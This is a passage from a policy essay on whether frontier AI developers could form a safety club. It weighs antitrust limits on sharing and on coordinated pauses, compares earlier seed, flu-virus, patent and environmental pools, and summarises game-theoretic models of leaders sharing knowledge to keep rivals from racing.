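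Three of the Forum's members now want a body with common standards. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that they hope to launch one by early 2027, without government oversight. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. As of September, the companies had not said how it would enforce any of this. The reported plan does not include a pool of shared models and data, so the three companies must have other reasons for wanting it.

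### How antitrust law limits the exchange

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, limits what competing companies can agree to do. Section 1 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

Most safety collaborations might pass that test, but Felstead worries that companies won't take the chance, because an investigation is expensive and embarrassing even for a company that wins. He suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic kept to released models. The Forum says it has built legal safeguards into its exchanges, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

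The hardest case is a coordinated pause. A developer whose model failed a safety threshold would notify its competitors, and all of them would stop developing that type of model until they had dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but it is also an agreement among competitors to produce less, which is close to the core of what the Sherman Act forbids.

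OpenAI's charter raises the same difficulty. In it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A company may decide alone to stop competing, but assisting a rival requires the rival's consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement that reduces competition. Felstead doubts that anyone will ever invoke the clause, partly because the charter sets no measurable conditions for it.

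Antitrust law is thus most troublesome for the part of a safety club that would matter most. Developers can exchange jailbreaks at fairly low legal risk, but they can't so easily promise each other to hold back a dangerous model. Felstead proposes several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which ensures that courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason and limits damages. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so the amendment would allow those that respond to a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review.
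- Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the exchange of information about cyber threats from antitrust law.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could restore the guidelines on collaboration among competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add explicit protection for safety research.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance, which is slower and more burdensome.

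Congress has moved towards the second of these. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff put forward a bipartisan bill in July 2026 with a narrow exemption for AI labs that share information about threats. The bill would make the Forum's existing exchanges legally safer, but it would not cover a pause because the exemption is limited to sharing information.

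Excluding outsiders can itself create antitrust problems. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, over bylaws that barred members from passing news to outsiders and let them make it harder for their competitors to join. A private club of leading AI developers that denied a valuable pool to smaller rivals might face a similar challenge. It would have a better defence if it admitted anyone who followed the safety rules. Governments could avoid much of the problem by setting up the club themselves and writing an antitrust exemption into law.

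### When the frontier developer owns what others want

Early access to an unreleased model is valuable to almost everyone except another frontier developer. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so they can find and fix flaws in important software before attackers exploit them. Meserole notes that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking ability.

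Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. By 30 April the UK AI Security Institute had evaluated a comparable model from a rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a version of which solved a complex simulated network that the institute had built for practice attacks. OpenAI also has its own programme for trusted defenders. Early access to Mythos would therefore have given OpenAI at most a few weeks' advantage.

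Access was worth far more to Europe. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that Europe is vulnerable without it. They call this a dependency because a private company grants the access and a foreign government can revoke it, as Washington briefly did in June.

Glasswing is the best evidence in this inventory that the owner of an AI model can withhold access that others badly want. But the owner is the frontier developer. Anthropic could require participants to follow safety rules, while they have little bargaining power to impose rules on Anthropic. They could offer reports of how the model performed and misbehaved, which the company would probably value, but it would receive many of these anyway because participants want the model to improve. A club built on this kind of access could spread good practice among followers, provided the leader already wanted to promote it.

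Glasswing also benefits people who never get access. When a participant fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update is safer. So although access is a club good, much of what participants produce with it is a public good. Shutting out a capable defender therefore leaves flaws in software that participants may use themselves.

### Why members would give safety knowledge away

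The economist Scott Barrett has observed this problem in international treaties. Treaties that provide for joint research rarely withhold the results from non-members, because withholding them would hurt the members. For instance, countries that together invent a cheap way to cut emissions want every other country to use it. A club can keep such knowledge secret, but that would defeat the club's purpose.

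Safety knowledge is perhaps the clearest case, since an accident at a leading developer could harm people everywhere. Suppose a club has found a way to make models less likely to escape human control. A leader outside the club might have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster if it joined and followed all the rules, 2 percent if it stayed out but received the discovery, and 4 percent if it stayed out without it. These figures are invented. If *j* is the chance that withholding the discovery persuades the leader to join, the risk from withholding is

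*j* × 1% + (1 − *j*) × 4%

This is below the 2 percent risk from sharing only if *j* is greater than two thirds, and few offers of safety research are likely to be that persuasive.

Even then, once the leader has refused, the club would do better to drop its threat and hand over the discovery, because the risk is 2 percent if it shares and 4 percent if it doesn't. A leader that foresees this can refuse and wait. The club could try to commit itself in advance by writing secrecy into its founding rules, but members would have strong reason to change those rules when the danger became real.

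Withholding a discovery does less harm if the leader already has good safety research. If the discovery would reduce the leader's risk only from 2.1 percent to 2, withholding it is worthwhile once that has about a 9 percent chance of bringing the leader into the club. But a discovery that makes so little difference also gives the leader little reason to join. The club is therefore likely to have strong leverage only over developers that it would be dangerous to leave uninformed.

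The Forum's plans fit Barrett's observation. It has set up a private channel for its members and intends to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies. But it will keep some material from the general public, because a published jailbreak would help attackers. That kind of secrecy protects members without penalizing a careful developer that doesn't join.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give another reason a leading state might supply safety without a club. A country with enough resources and enough at stake can gain from providing a public good even if nobody else contributes. The United States, for example, stood to gain from safer Soviet nuclear weapons because an accidental launch could have killed millions of Americans.

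The United States has shared its nuclear safety technology selectively, according to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. In later decades, the United States declined to give China and Pakistan its more advanced locks, although it helped Pakistan with simpler measures to guard its weapons.

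Ding's explanation depends on how much a transfer reveals. Officials could describe the idea of a coded lock without discussing how a warhead worked. But engineers build advanced locks deep into the weapon, so helping another country install one could mean learning about that country's weapon design and revealing some of one's own. The recipient may be just as wary, since a foreign lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

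These cases limit Barrett's argument but don't overturn it. The United States did withhold safety technology from countries whose accidents could have harmed it. But it withheld the locks because it feared what else they would reveal, not to reserve them as a reward for joining an agreement.

AI safety research often has the same double character. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety measures also advance a model's capabilities, and that others need advanced capabilities to work at all. One example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell. A club might reasonably keep such work from a reckless outsider, because sharing it to make that developer safer could also speed up its progress.

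A club could credibly withhold research of this kind, and a developer would want it for commercial reasons. But frontier developers produce much of it themselves. A club of followers would have to discover something the leaders had missed and keep it secret long enough for membership to be worth the dues.

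## Earlier pools and who stayed out of them

Seed companies, vaccine makers and electronics firms that already owned good assets have all had the chance to join a pool. Their choices are the closest thing to direct evidence of how a frontier developer might respond. Two environmental programmes add evidence about what companies do after joining.

### Seeds

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, adopted in 2001, set up a shared pool of seeds and other plant material. Breeders need this material because a new wheat, for example, may depend on a disease-resistance gene that survives only in an old variety or a wild relative. The pool covers 64 food and forage crops. According to Nnadozie, the treaty's secretary, it holds about 2.6 million samples, and users have exchanged nearly seven million since 2007.

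Governments join the treaty, and companies use the pool by signing a standard contract. A company owes 0.77 percent of its gross sales of a new variety if the variety contains material from the pool and the company stops others from using it for research and breeding, as a patent may do. The company can instead choose to pay 0.5 percent of its sales of everything it breeds from that crop. Under the first plan, a company that leaves its new variety open to other breeders doesn't have to pay. The money goes to a fund that mainly helps farmers in developing countries conserve crop diversity.

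The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) hosts the treaty, and FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025) lists what the fund had received by 16 May 2025. Users of the pool had paid $824,680, or 2.2 percent of the $36.9 million total. Governments had given 90 percent, with Norway and Italy giving by far the most. Seed industry associations had donated another $1.4 million, but nothing since 2023.

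Only six users had paid anything, and 89 percent of the money came from one of them, the Dutch vegetable seed company Nunhems. At the rate of 0.77 percent, the six payments would correspond to about $107 million in sales over the life of the system. The world's seed companies sell tens of billions of dollars of seed every year.

Some of the shortfall may be due to delay, since a new variety can take a decade or more to breed. User payments stood at $391,721 in 2022, according to a Convention on Biological Diversity document, so they more than doubled in about three years but remain tiny.

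Large breeders had little need for the pool. *Summary of user opinions, following interviews with members of the seed industry* (Moeller, 2014) reports the views of 18 people from 12 companies and three trade associations. They said that larger companies can often rely on their own seed collections and seldom need outside material. When they do, it is usually for a particular trait, such as disease resistance. Smaller companies need outside material more regularly. A commercial breeder can keep producing new varieties from its own best lines for decades.

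When large breeders do want new breeding material, they prefer to get it from competitors, whose varieties have already lost most of their unwanted traits. Many samples in public collections still need years of preparatory breeding. Breeders usually pay competitors a fee for access, plus royalties if the borrowed plant becomes a parent or grandparent of a new variety, and they regarded these terms as fair and predictable. Most respondents found legal uncertainty harder to tolerate than high costs, so a cheaper contract might not have attracted them if its obligations were still unclear.

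These companies had an interest in playing down the pool's value because governments were considering whether to charge them more for it. The wider industry had the same interest when the consultant Thomas Nickson set out the commercial users' view in Seed World's *Breeding Under the Treaty on the Line*. He puts use of the treaty's material in maize, soybean and cotton at "close to zero" and says most of the commercial interest is in certain vegetables.

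But the payment record supports them. Nunhems and the second-largest payer, Bejo Zaden, both breed vegetables, and Moeller's respondents said that vegetable breeders need new material more often because consumers' tastes change from year to year. Size alone did not keep companies away either. According to the Access to Seeds Index, the first payment under the contract came from Bayer, one of the world's largest seed companies, which owned Nunhems until 2018. So a leading company did pay for material in a part of the business where its own collection was not enough.

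### A member that spared its own companies

Breeders could also get much of the same material without signing the contract. The United States ratified the treaty in 2016, but its Department of Agriculture, which runs a very large public seed collection, sends most seeds to American addresses without a contract. *The Use of the SMTA by the USDA* (Meienberg and Kloppenburg, 2025) reports that the department distributed about 180,000 samples in 2024, about 153,000 of them to domestic users. Companies took 54 percent of that year's sorghum samples. The paper estimates that these domestic shipments make up at least 28 percent of the relevant seed transfers worldwide.

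They also quote a 2011 report by three campaign groups that comes close to a natural experiment. ICRISAT, an international research institute based in India, supplied sorghum seeds under the treaty's contract, and the American collection held many of the same seeds. Over six years, the American collection's customers, mostly companies and commercially minded university breeders, ordered four times as many of these seeds from that collection as from ICRISAT. Some of them probably found it easier to order from an American supplier, so the contract may not explain the whole difference.

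The department's practice follows from how the U.S. government interprets the treaty. In 2008 President George W. Bush told the Senate that the shared system did not cover transfers of American material to American users. Meienberg and Kloppenburg argue that this contradicts the treaty's text, and say virtually every other member uses the contract at home as well as abroad.

A safety club that tried to bind companies through their governments would run the same risk, because a state could interpret the agreement in a way that exempted its developers. The club would need to spell out what each government must require at home, and some governments might refuse to join on those terms.

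### Twelve years of talks about better terms

In 2013 the treaty's members began negotiating changes that would bring in more money from users. One idea was a subscription, under which a company would pay a small share of its seed sales every year and use the pool freely. A group of seed companies pledged in 2017 to try it, but withdrew the pledge after talks stalled in 2019 over payment rates and whether companies should also pay to use genetic sequences stored in databases.

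By July 2025 the proposed rates for a full subscription ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 percent of total seed sales, according to Wageningen University & Research. A company with sales of $10 billion would pay $1 million to $10 million a year. Even at the lowest rate, it would pay more in its first year than all users had paid since the system began.

The members met in Lima in November 2025 and failed to agree. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025) describes a standoff over three issues. Most developing countries wanted every user to subscribe, while many developed countries wanted to keep the option of paying only for particular material. Developing countries also wanted mandatory payments for the use of genetic sequences. These sequences let a breeder benefit from a plant without ordering its seeds. Developed countries wanted the pool to cover more crops.

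The dispute over crops shows how hard it is to improve a weak pool. Developed countries argued that a larger pool would attract more paying users. Developing countries, which would supply much of the new material, were reluctant to add it when the existing pool had earned so little. Each side was waiting for the other to contribute first. A club of AI followers could easily get stuck in the same way.

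Under the chair's last-minute compromise, members would have adopted a new contract and left the rates blank until the next session. Many developing countries objected that they had received a complex legal text in English only, on the final evening, after days of closed meetings. The members took note of the compromise without adopting it. FAO's *Message from the Secretary* (2026) confirms that they did not reach the outcome they sought, so the old terms still apply.

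The treaty has been far more successful as a service to researchers. Public institutions signed most of its contracts, and the number of available samples has more than doubled since 2013. It attracted the users who needed it most but earned very little from the wealthiest companies.

### Viruses

A flu vaccine maker cannot build its own stock of the strain that will cause the next pandemic, because that strain may not exist yet. It depends on a network of laboratories, coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), that collects samples from patients around the world and prepares viruses for making vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu to the network. It objected that companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

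WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies outside the laboratory network sign a contract with WHO to receive them. A vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 percent of the pandemic vaccine it produces, reserving at least 10 percent for WHO at affordable prices, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also owe annual payments, which WHO set at a total of about $28 million a year. That is roughly 34 times what seed companies and other users paid under the Plant Treaty in its entire history.

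GSK, Sanofi Pasteur and Seqirus, three of the leading makers of flu vaccine, all joined by signing contracts. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* records 15 agreements with makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs, up from 11 in June 2017. Those 11 had secured about four times as much pandemic vaccine as was available during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, according to Access Accelerated's *NCD Resource Library*. The 2009 figure is presumably the amount available to WHO, since the companies promise only a fraction of their output.

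The difficulty of getting samples elsewhere is a good explanation for this success. Old strains are no substitute for a new one, and a company that received the new strain a few weeks late in an emergency could lose much of the market. But the companies had other reasons to sign. They have to deliver most of what they promised only if a pandemic arrives, and they could pick the commitments that suited them. They also rely on the same laboratories for seasonal strains every year. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* excludes seasonal flu, so companies get those strains without a contract, but they still have good reason to stay on friendly terms with WHO.

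WHO's control of the samples is also incomplete. Scientists can rebuild a flu virus from its published genetic sequence, and the framework left open whether a company that works from a sequence owes anything. WHO's members closed a different gap in 2019 by making clear that a company may need a contract even if it uses the samples only indirectly. The rule would also be hard to enforce when it mattered most, because denying a new pandemic strain to a capable vaccine maker that had not signed would leave the world with less vaccine.

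Governments have since tried to extend the idea to other diseases. An early draft of the WHO Pandemic Agreement included a similar list of commitments. Knowledge Ecology International (2023) pointed out that the draft spelled out only one of them, an option to give WHO access to 20 percent of production, half as a donation and half at affordable prices. The agreement WHO's members adopted in May 2025 kept the 20 percent as a target for participating manufacturers, with at least 10 percent of production donated.

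However, the members left the working rules to a separate annex on access to pathogens, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt that annex. The agreement's adoption in 2025 therefore did not bind any vaccine makers. Countries had agreed in outline on what companies should give, but still had to settle who must sign a contract, when, and what they would get in return.

### Patents

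WHO opened the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool in May 2020, at Costa Rica's suggestion. It invited the owners of vaccines, drugs and tests to license their patents and share their data and manufacturing know-how, so that factories everywhere could make these products. Joining was voluntary, and the companies behind the leading vaccines, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, did not license them through the pool. Pfizer's chief executive called the idea "nonsense".

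The early contributors were public bodies, such as the Spanish National Research Council and the US National Institutes of Health. The first private vaccine maker to join was Taiwan's Medigen, in August 2023, three months after WHO had declared the emergency over. allAfrica reported that people in seven countries had received just over three million doses of Medigen's vaccine, a tiny share of the billions given worldwide.

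The pool offered the leaders almost nothing they needed. They already had working vaccines, and sharing their know-how could have helped rivals compete with them for years. Medigen had much less to lose, and the pool could bring it partners and attention it would have struggled to find alone.

The leaders did agree to some sharing. AstraZeneca licensed its vaccine directly to the Serum Institute of India. In November 2021 Pfizer agreed to license its COVID-19 pill, Paxlovid, through another body, the Medicines Patent Pool. That licence let generic manufacturers supply 95 mostly poorer countries, home to about half the world's people, while Pfizer kept the rich markets for itself. So a leader may contribute to a pool when it can choose its partners and protect its most profitable business.

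Patent pools in electronics have been better at recruiting members, because the members need each other's patents. A device that plays a standard video format may use patents from a dozen companies, and selling it without a licence to all of them risks a lawsuit. The companies can pool these patents and license the whole set for a single fee, but any owner can stay out and charge for its patents separately.

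*To Join or Not to Join* (Layne-Farrar and Lerner, 2011) examines which patent owners join pools. Companies that also make products were more likely to join than companies that only own patents. The rule for dividing the income also affected who joined. Many pools pay each member according to how many patents it contributes, which appeals most to companies whose patents are of similar value.

An invented example shows why a company might stay out of a patent pool. The pool earns 100 from ten patents. One company owns two important ones, which it could license itself for 35. If the pool pays by the number of patents, the company would receive only 20, so it stays out. If the company also makes devices, joining could raise its profit on them by 20, because licensing becomes simpler and the format spreads faster. Membership would then be worth 40, so it would join. Paying by value would also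 bring it in, but the members would have to agree on what each patent is worth.

A safety club would face the same problem in deciding what each member's contribution is worth. Crediting members by the number of models or the volume of data they share would undervalue a developer with one exceptional model. Layne-Farrar and Lerner's evidence suggests that frontier developers should be more willing to join because they sell products. But the patents in a standard are complements, since every device needs all of them, whereas one general AI model mostly replaces another. Pooling models is therefore probably less likely to succeed than patent pools suggest.

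### Conduct after joining

A safety club needs more than members, and a case from the chemical industry shows how little recruitment can achieve alone. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The American industry's trade association responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a set of codes for preventing pollution, running plants safely and similar matters. The association required members to adopt the codes, and in return they shared in whatever public trust the programme earned.

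King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner. They took the emissions that American chemical plants reported to a government register from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its line of business. They could then track this relative performance over time for members and for chemical companies that had not joined.

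Large companies were more likely to be members, and so were companies that polluted more than others in their line of business. King and Lenox found no sign that membership sped up improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. In those years the programme had no compulsory outside audits and did not expel companies for breaking the codes, so a poor performer could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much to improve.

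The companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the emissions figures don't capture. For example, a company that expected trouble cutting its pollution might have been especially keen on a good label. That would explain part of the slower improvement, but it would be just as worrying for a safety club, which could attract developers that mainly want a reputation for being careful.

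The results for ISO 14001 are more hopeful. To be certified, a plant must set up a system for managing its environmental effects and let outside auditors check it, though the standard sets no limits on emissions. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared certified and uncertified plants among more than 3,000 that US law treats as major sources of air pollution. Certified plants cut their emissions more, even after the study accounted for each plant's earlier emissions and record of obeying the law, and for the possibility that cleaner plants were more likely to join.

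In a companion study of about 3,700 plants, Potoski and Prakash found that certified plants also complied better with government regulations. They favour the obvious explanation for the contrast with Responsible Care, which is outside audits, but the programmes also differed in other ways. ISO 14001 began in 1996, just as King and Lenox's data end, and it certifies single plants in many industries, while Responsible Care enrolled whole companies in the chemical industry. Comparing the two programmes therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the audits.

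The audits also only had to check whether a plant had a management system and followed it. An auditor of a frontier developer might have to judge whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, which is much harder. Still, the two studies suggest that a safety club should not rely on its members' good intentions, even if the most important companies have joined.

### What drew in the well-supplied companies

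Four of these cases involved an offer of shared resources, and the leading companies' responses varied with what they lacked.

| Pool | Did leading companies lack what it offered? | Could they get it without joining? | When did they have to give something? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Rarely, except in some vegetables | Often | When they sold a restricted variety | Made little use of it |
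| Flu samples | Yes, whenever a new strain appeared | With difficulty | Mostly in a pandemic | Signed contracts |
| COVID-19 technology | No | They already had their own | On joining | Stayed out |
| Patents for a standard | Yes, each other's patents | Yes, through separate deals | On joining | Joined more often if they made products |

No company, however rich, could use its own assets to replace the flu samples or standard patents held by others. Some companies could do so with seeds and COVID-19 technology. This difference mattered much more than the size of the pool. The seed collection is enormous, but a large maize breeder had better material of its own, whereas a single sample of a new flu strain could be indispensable to a company with a century of experience.

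The flu framework is the only one of the four in which a public body drew leading companies into substantial obligations to outsiders. It had three advantages: companies could not make the resource in advance, the framework controlled most of the supply, and most of the obligations would take effect later, if at all. It is impossible to tell from one success which of these a club could do without. If the companies signed mainly because the obligations seemed remote, a safety club could not expect the same response, since its members would have to follow the rules from the day they joined.

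The seed treaty required money, the COVID-19 pool required technology, and the environmental programmes required better management. None required a company to hold back its best product, as a safety club might one day require of a frontier developer.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange reports of new attacks on AI models. These reports are perhaps AI's closest equivalent to flu samples. But an AI developer can release its model without them, whereas a vaccine maker needs the right strain to have a product to sell. The developer therefore probably would not accept burdensome rules to obtain the reports.

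## When a leader shares in order to keep rivals from racing

A frontier developer that needs nothing from a pool may still worry that, without one, followers will race to catch up. A racing follower can cause accidents that harm everyone, and it might eventually overtake the leader. The leader could therefore offer to share some of its technology in return for a promise not to race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model this bargain between two states and ask when it would hold with no higher authority to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

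The paper is a preliminary draft, and no journal version seems to have appeared. Stafford and Trager prove one of their two main results and base the other partly on numerical calculations.

### How the bargain works

Each state has a stock of basic AI knowledge, which brings in income straight away, and the leader starts with more of it. Both want to be the first to develop transformative AI, a breakthrough that would change the balance between them. Neither knows how much knowledge this will take. Each period has the same steps:

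1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock.
3. Its research may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that hurts both states equally.
4. A discovery that goes beyond what either state knew may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race.
5. If the race goes on, the state with more knowledge can hand some over. The recipient runs no risk of failure from this knowledge, because the leader has already tested it.

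Without a deal, both states race, though the follower may drop out if it falls far enough behind. Under the deal, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older unit of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds a unit it owes, or the follower does any research, the deal ends for good and the race resumes.

The leader gains because it is sure to reach transformative AI first. The follower gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

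### Neither too close nor too far behind

When basic knowledge brings in little income, a follower that is far enough behind stops racing, because it has almost no chance of winning and smaller discoveries don't repay the cost of research. In some of these cases, the follower stops only if the leader shares. The leader then shares to prevent the follower's accidents rather than because it fears losing.

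When basic knowledge is more valuable, even a follower with no hope of winning would keep doing research for the income. The leader then shares only if the follower is close enough to threaten its lead, and the follower accepts only if it is far enough behind to prefer a deal to racing. A deal may therefore need a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. They find it when discoveries are frequent, any one of them is unlikely to be transformative AI, and the stakes of winning are high.

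Their worked case uses these values:

- δ = 0.95. Income one period from now is worth 95 percent of the same income today.
- ν = 0.4. This is the chance that a period of research produces a discovery.
- θ = 0.1. This is the chance that a discovery at the frontier turns out to be transformative AI.
- λφ = 0.25. This is the cost of a failure to each state, λ, times the chance that a period of research causes one, φ.
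- α = 0.9. This is the income per period from a unit of knowledge that only one state has. If both have it, each gets half.
- τ = 1 and κ = 4. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 every period and the loser loses 4.

The table shows what each state would do at different gaps, measured in units of knowledge. The chances of winning follow from the model's rules.

| Gap | Follower's chance of winning an open race | Follower's choice | Leader's choice |
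|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Race | Share |
| 2 | 24% | Keep the deal | Share |
| 3 | 17% | Keep the deal | Refuse to share |

At larger gaps, the leader still refuses to share. Handing over one unit halves the leader's income from it, a loss of 0.45 per period, or 8.55 in present value. A follower that races will eventually make the same discoveries itself, so refusing mostly delays this loss, but the leader keeps the full income until then. With a very distant follower, the leader would lose about 41.8 in present value by sharing and about 39.6 from a race, including losses from the follower's accidents.

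The risk of defeat can reverse this. Losing the race instead of winning it lowers a developer's payoff by 5 a period, or 95 in total when discounted to the moment of the breakthrough. A modest chance of defeat is therefore enough to make sharing worthwhile for the leader, but at a gap of 3 that chance is too small. If the loser's loss were only 1 instead of 4, the follower would accept a deal at any gap and the leader would refuse at every gap. High stakes can thus make cooperation easier, because the leader has more to lose.

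The value of basic knowledge, α, matters just as much. With the other values unchanged, a very distant follower would give up on its own if α were below about 0.33. If α were between 0.33 and 0.5, the leader would share with the follower to prevent accidents. Above 0.5, the leader would refuse to share, as it does in the worked case.

### Why knowledge can succeed where cash fails

The leader could instead pay the follower to stay out of the race. The gap between them would then grow, because the leader would keep making discoveries and the follower would get none. As the follower became less of a threat, the leader would have less reason to keep paying. A follower that foresaw this would resume racing while it still had a chance, and a leader that expected this might never start paying. One large payment in advance also fails, because the follower can take the money and race anyway.

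Sharing knowledge keeps the gap between leader and follower constant, so the follower can always go back to racing if the leader cheats. Cash deals tend to break down when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off, though Stafford and Trager do find cases where cash works and sharing knowledge doesn't.

The leader could also let the follower use its models without revealing how they work. Stafford and Trager mention this option but don't analyse it. It seems to share the weakness of cash, because renting a model doesn't teach a country to build one, though a model that was good at AI research might help. A safety club could use access to a privately held model to discipline followers, since access is easy to cut off, but followers are safer with knowledge that the leader can't take back.

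So far each state has been able to see everything the other does, but Stafford and Trager also consider a follower that can do research in secret. It can't openly use what it learns, and any failure reveals the secret research, but until it is caught it keeps receiving the leader's knowledge. Sometimes this makes the follower better off cheating, and a leader that expects cheating will offer nothing. The follower does better by keeping the deal when, for example, transformative AI is a long way off or failures are very likely or damaging.

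In another version, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over a unit on a fixed schedule. This can work, but it can also break down if the leader makes no discoveries for a while, because the leader may then have nothing left to hand over and the follower can't tell that from cheating. In each version, only one side's actions are hidden, whereas rival AI programmes would probably both have something to hide.

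In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue that better monitoring doesn't always help. They model two firms that can each stop racing for good, but each suspects that the other may never stop. If detection is slow enough, both may race until disaster. But when trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to achieve, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first.

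### What a pool would do to the bargain

A club's pool of models and data would narrow the gap between leader and follower, which could make a deal more or less likely. In the worked example, moving the follower from three steps behind to two would make the leader willing to deal, but moving it from two steps behind to one would make the follower unwilling. The model's steps don't correspond to any particular number of months, so a club would have trouble predicting which effect its pool would have.

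The multinational plans to pool computing power and data could influence the leaders even if the pool contained nothing they wanted, because a leader might share some of its technology to keep the pool's members from building a rival model. But sharing for this reason would also reward countries for threatening to race, and some might expand their AI programmes mainly to have something to trade away.

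The bargain looks least promising among the frontier developers. They are sometimes only weeks apart, and a company that close to the lead has little reason to give up its chance of winning. A deal between a leader and a country some months behind is more plausible.

A follower too far behind for the leader to want a deal could also compensate the leader for accepting one. In the model, at a gap of 3, the leader gains only about 0.5 in present value by refusing, while the follower is nearly 6 better off with the deal than with a race. Compensation of 0.12 for each unit of knowledge would persuade the leader to accept. Followers might provide it as specialised data or cheap electricity, so their contributions to a pool would have a more modest but useful purpose.

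The more a leader's ideas spread without a deal, the less it has to offer or withhold, which weakens the bargain. In Stafford and Trager's model, the follower learns what the leader knows only by repeating the work or receiving it as a gift. But in Gan's model, a follower six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader without any deal. That figure comes from fitting the model to assumed lags, not from measurement.

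### Who gives up the dangerous technology

The bargain's main limit for a safety club is that it doesn't restrain the leader. The follower gives up transformative AI, while the leader keeps pursuing it and only has to share older knowledge. In the worked case with a gap of 2, an open race would produce transformative AI after about 23.5 periods on average, and the deal would delay it only to 25.

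The expected number of failures would fall by almost half because only one state would be doing research. Stafford and Trager also expect that a leader under less pressure would cut fewer corners on safety, but their model does not include safety spending. They acknowledge that a complete ban on the most dangerous technologies might be better for humanity.

Their historical example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has a similar imbalance. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading to states without it. Many countries, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them.

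The final text of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons something in return for not acquiring them. Article IV commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but says these must not hamper their economic or technological development. The five recognised nuclear powers must eventually give up their weapons, but the treaty sets no date.

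Enforcement is just as uneven. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the IAEA can inspect and report. But only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions, and the five nuclear powers each hold a veto there. The treaty's members remain divided over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses, Khotcholava (2026) writes in *The fault lines that persist six months on*. However, the treaty's 2026 review conference deadlocked over Iran, Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, so unequal duties were not the immediate cause of its failure.

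The treaty has a fairly good record of restraining followers. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. It is uncertain how much of this is due to shared technology, because alliances also gave many countries protection without a bomb of their own. Stafford and Trager cite one study that found the prospect of civilian nuclear help persuaded some states to join the treaty, but others that found states receiving such help were more likely to seek weapons.

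The United States also tried to steer certain countries away from weapons by helping with their reactors and space programmes. Boston University's *Sarkar Publishes Journal Article on U.S. Nonproliferation Policy* lists India, West Germany, Israel and Egypt as cases. India and Israel built nuclear weapons anyway.

A leader can have good reasons to pause that don't involve a pool. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which the leader pauses while the firm behind keeps racing. The leader first advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. It waits because a disaster would end its own profits. The heads of several leading American companies have voiced support for slowing development. In Gan's model, the mutual pause can last 25.5 months instead of about 19 if both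 countries also carry out an agreed amount of safety research.

### What rivals learn about each other

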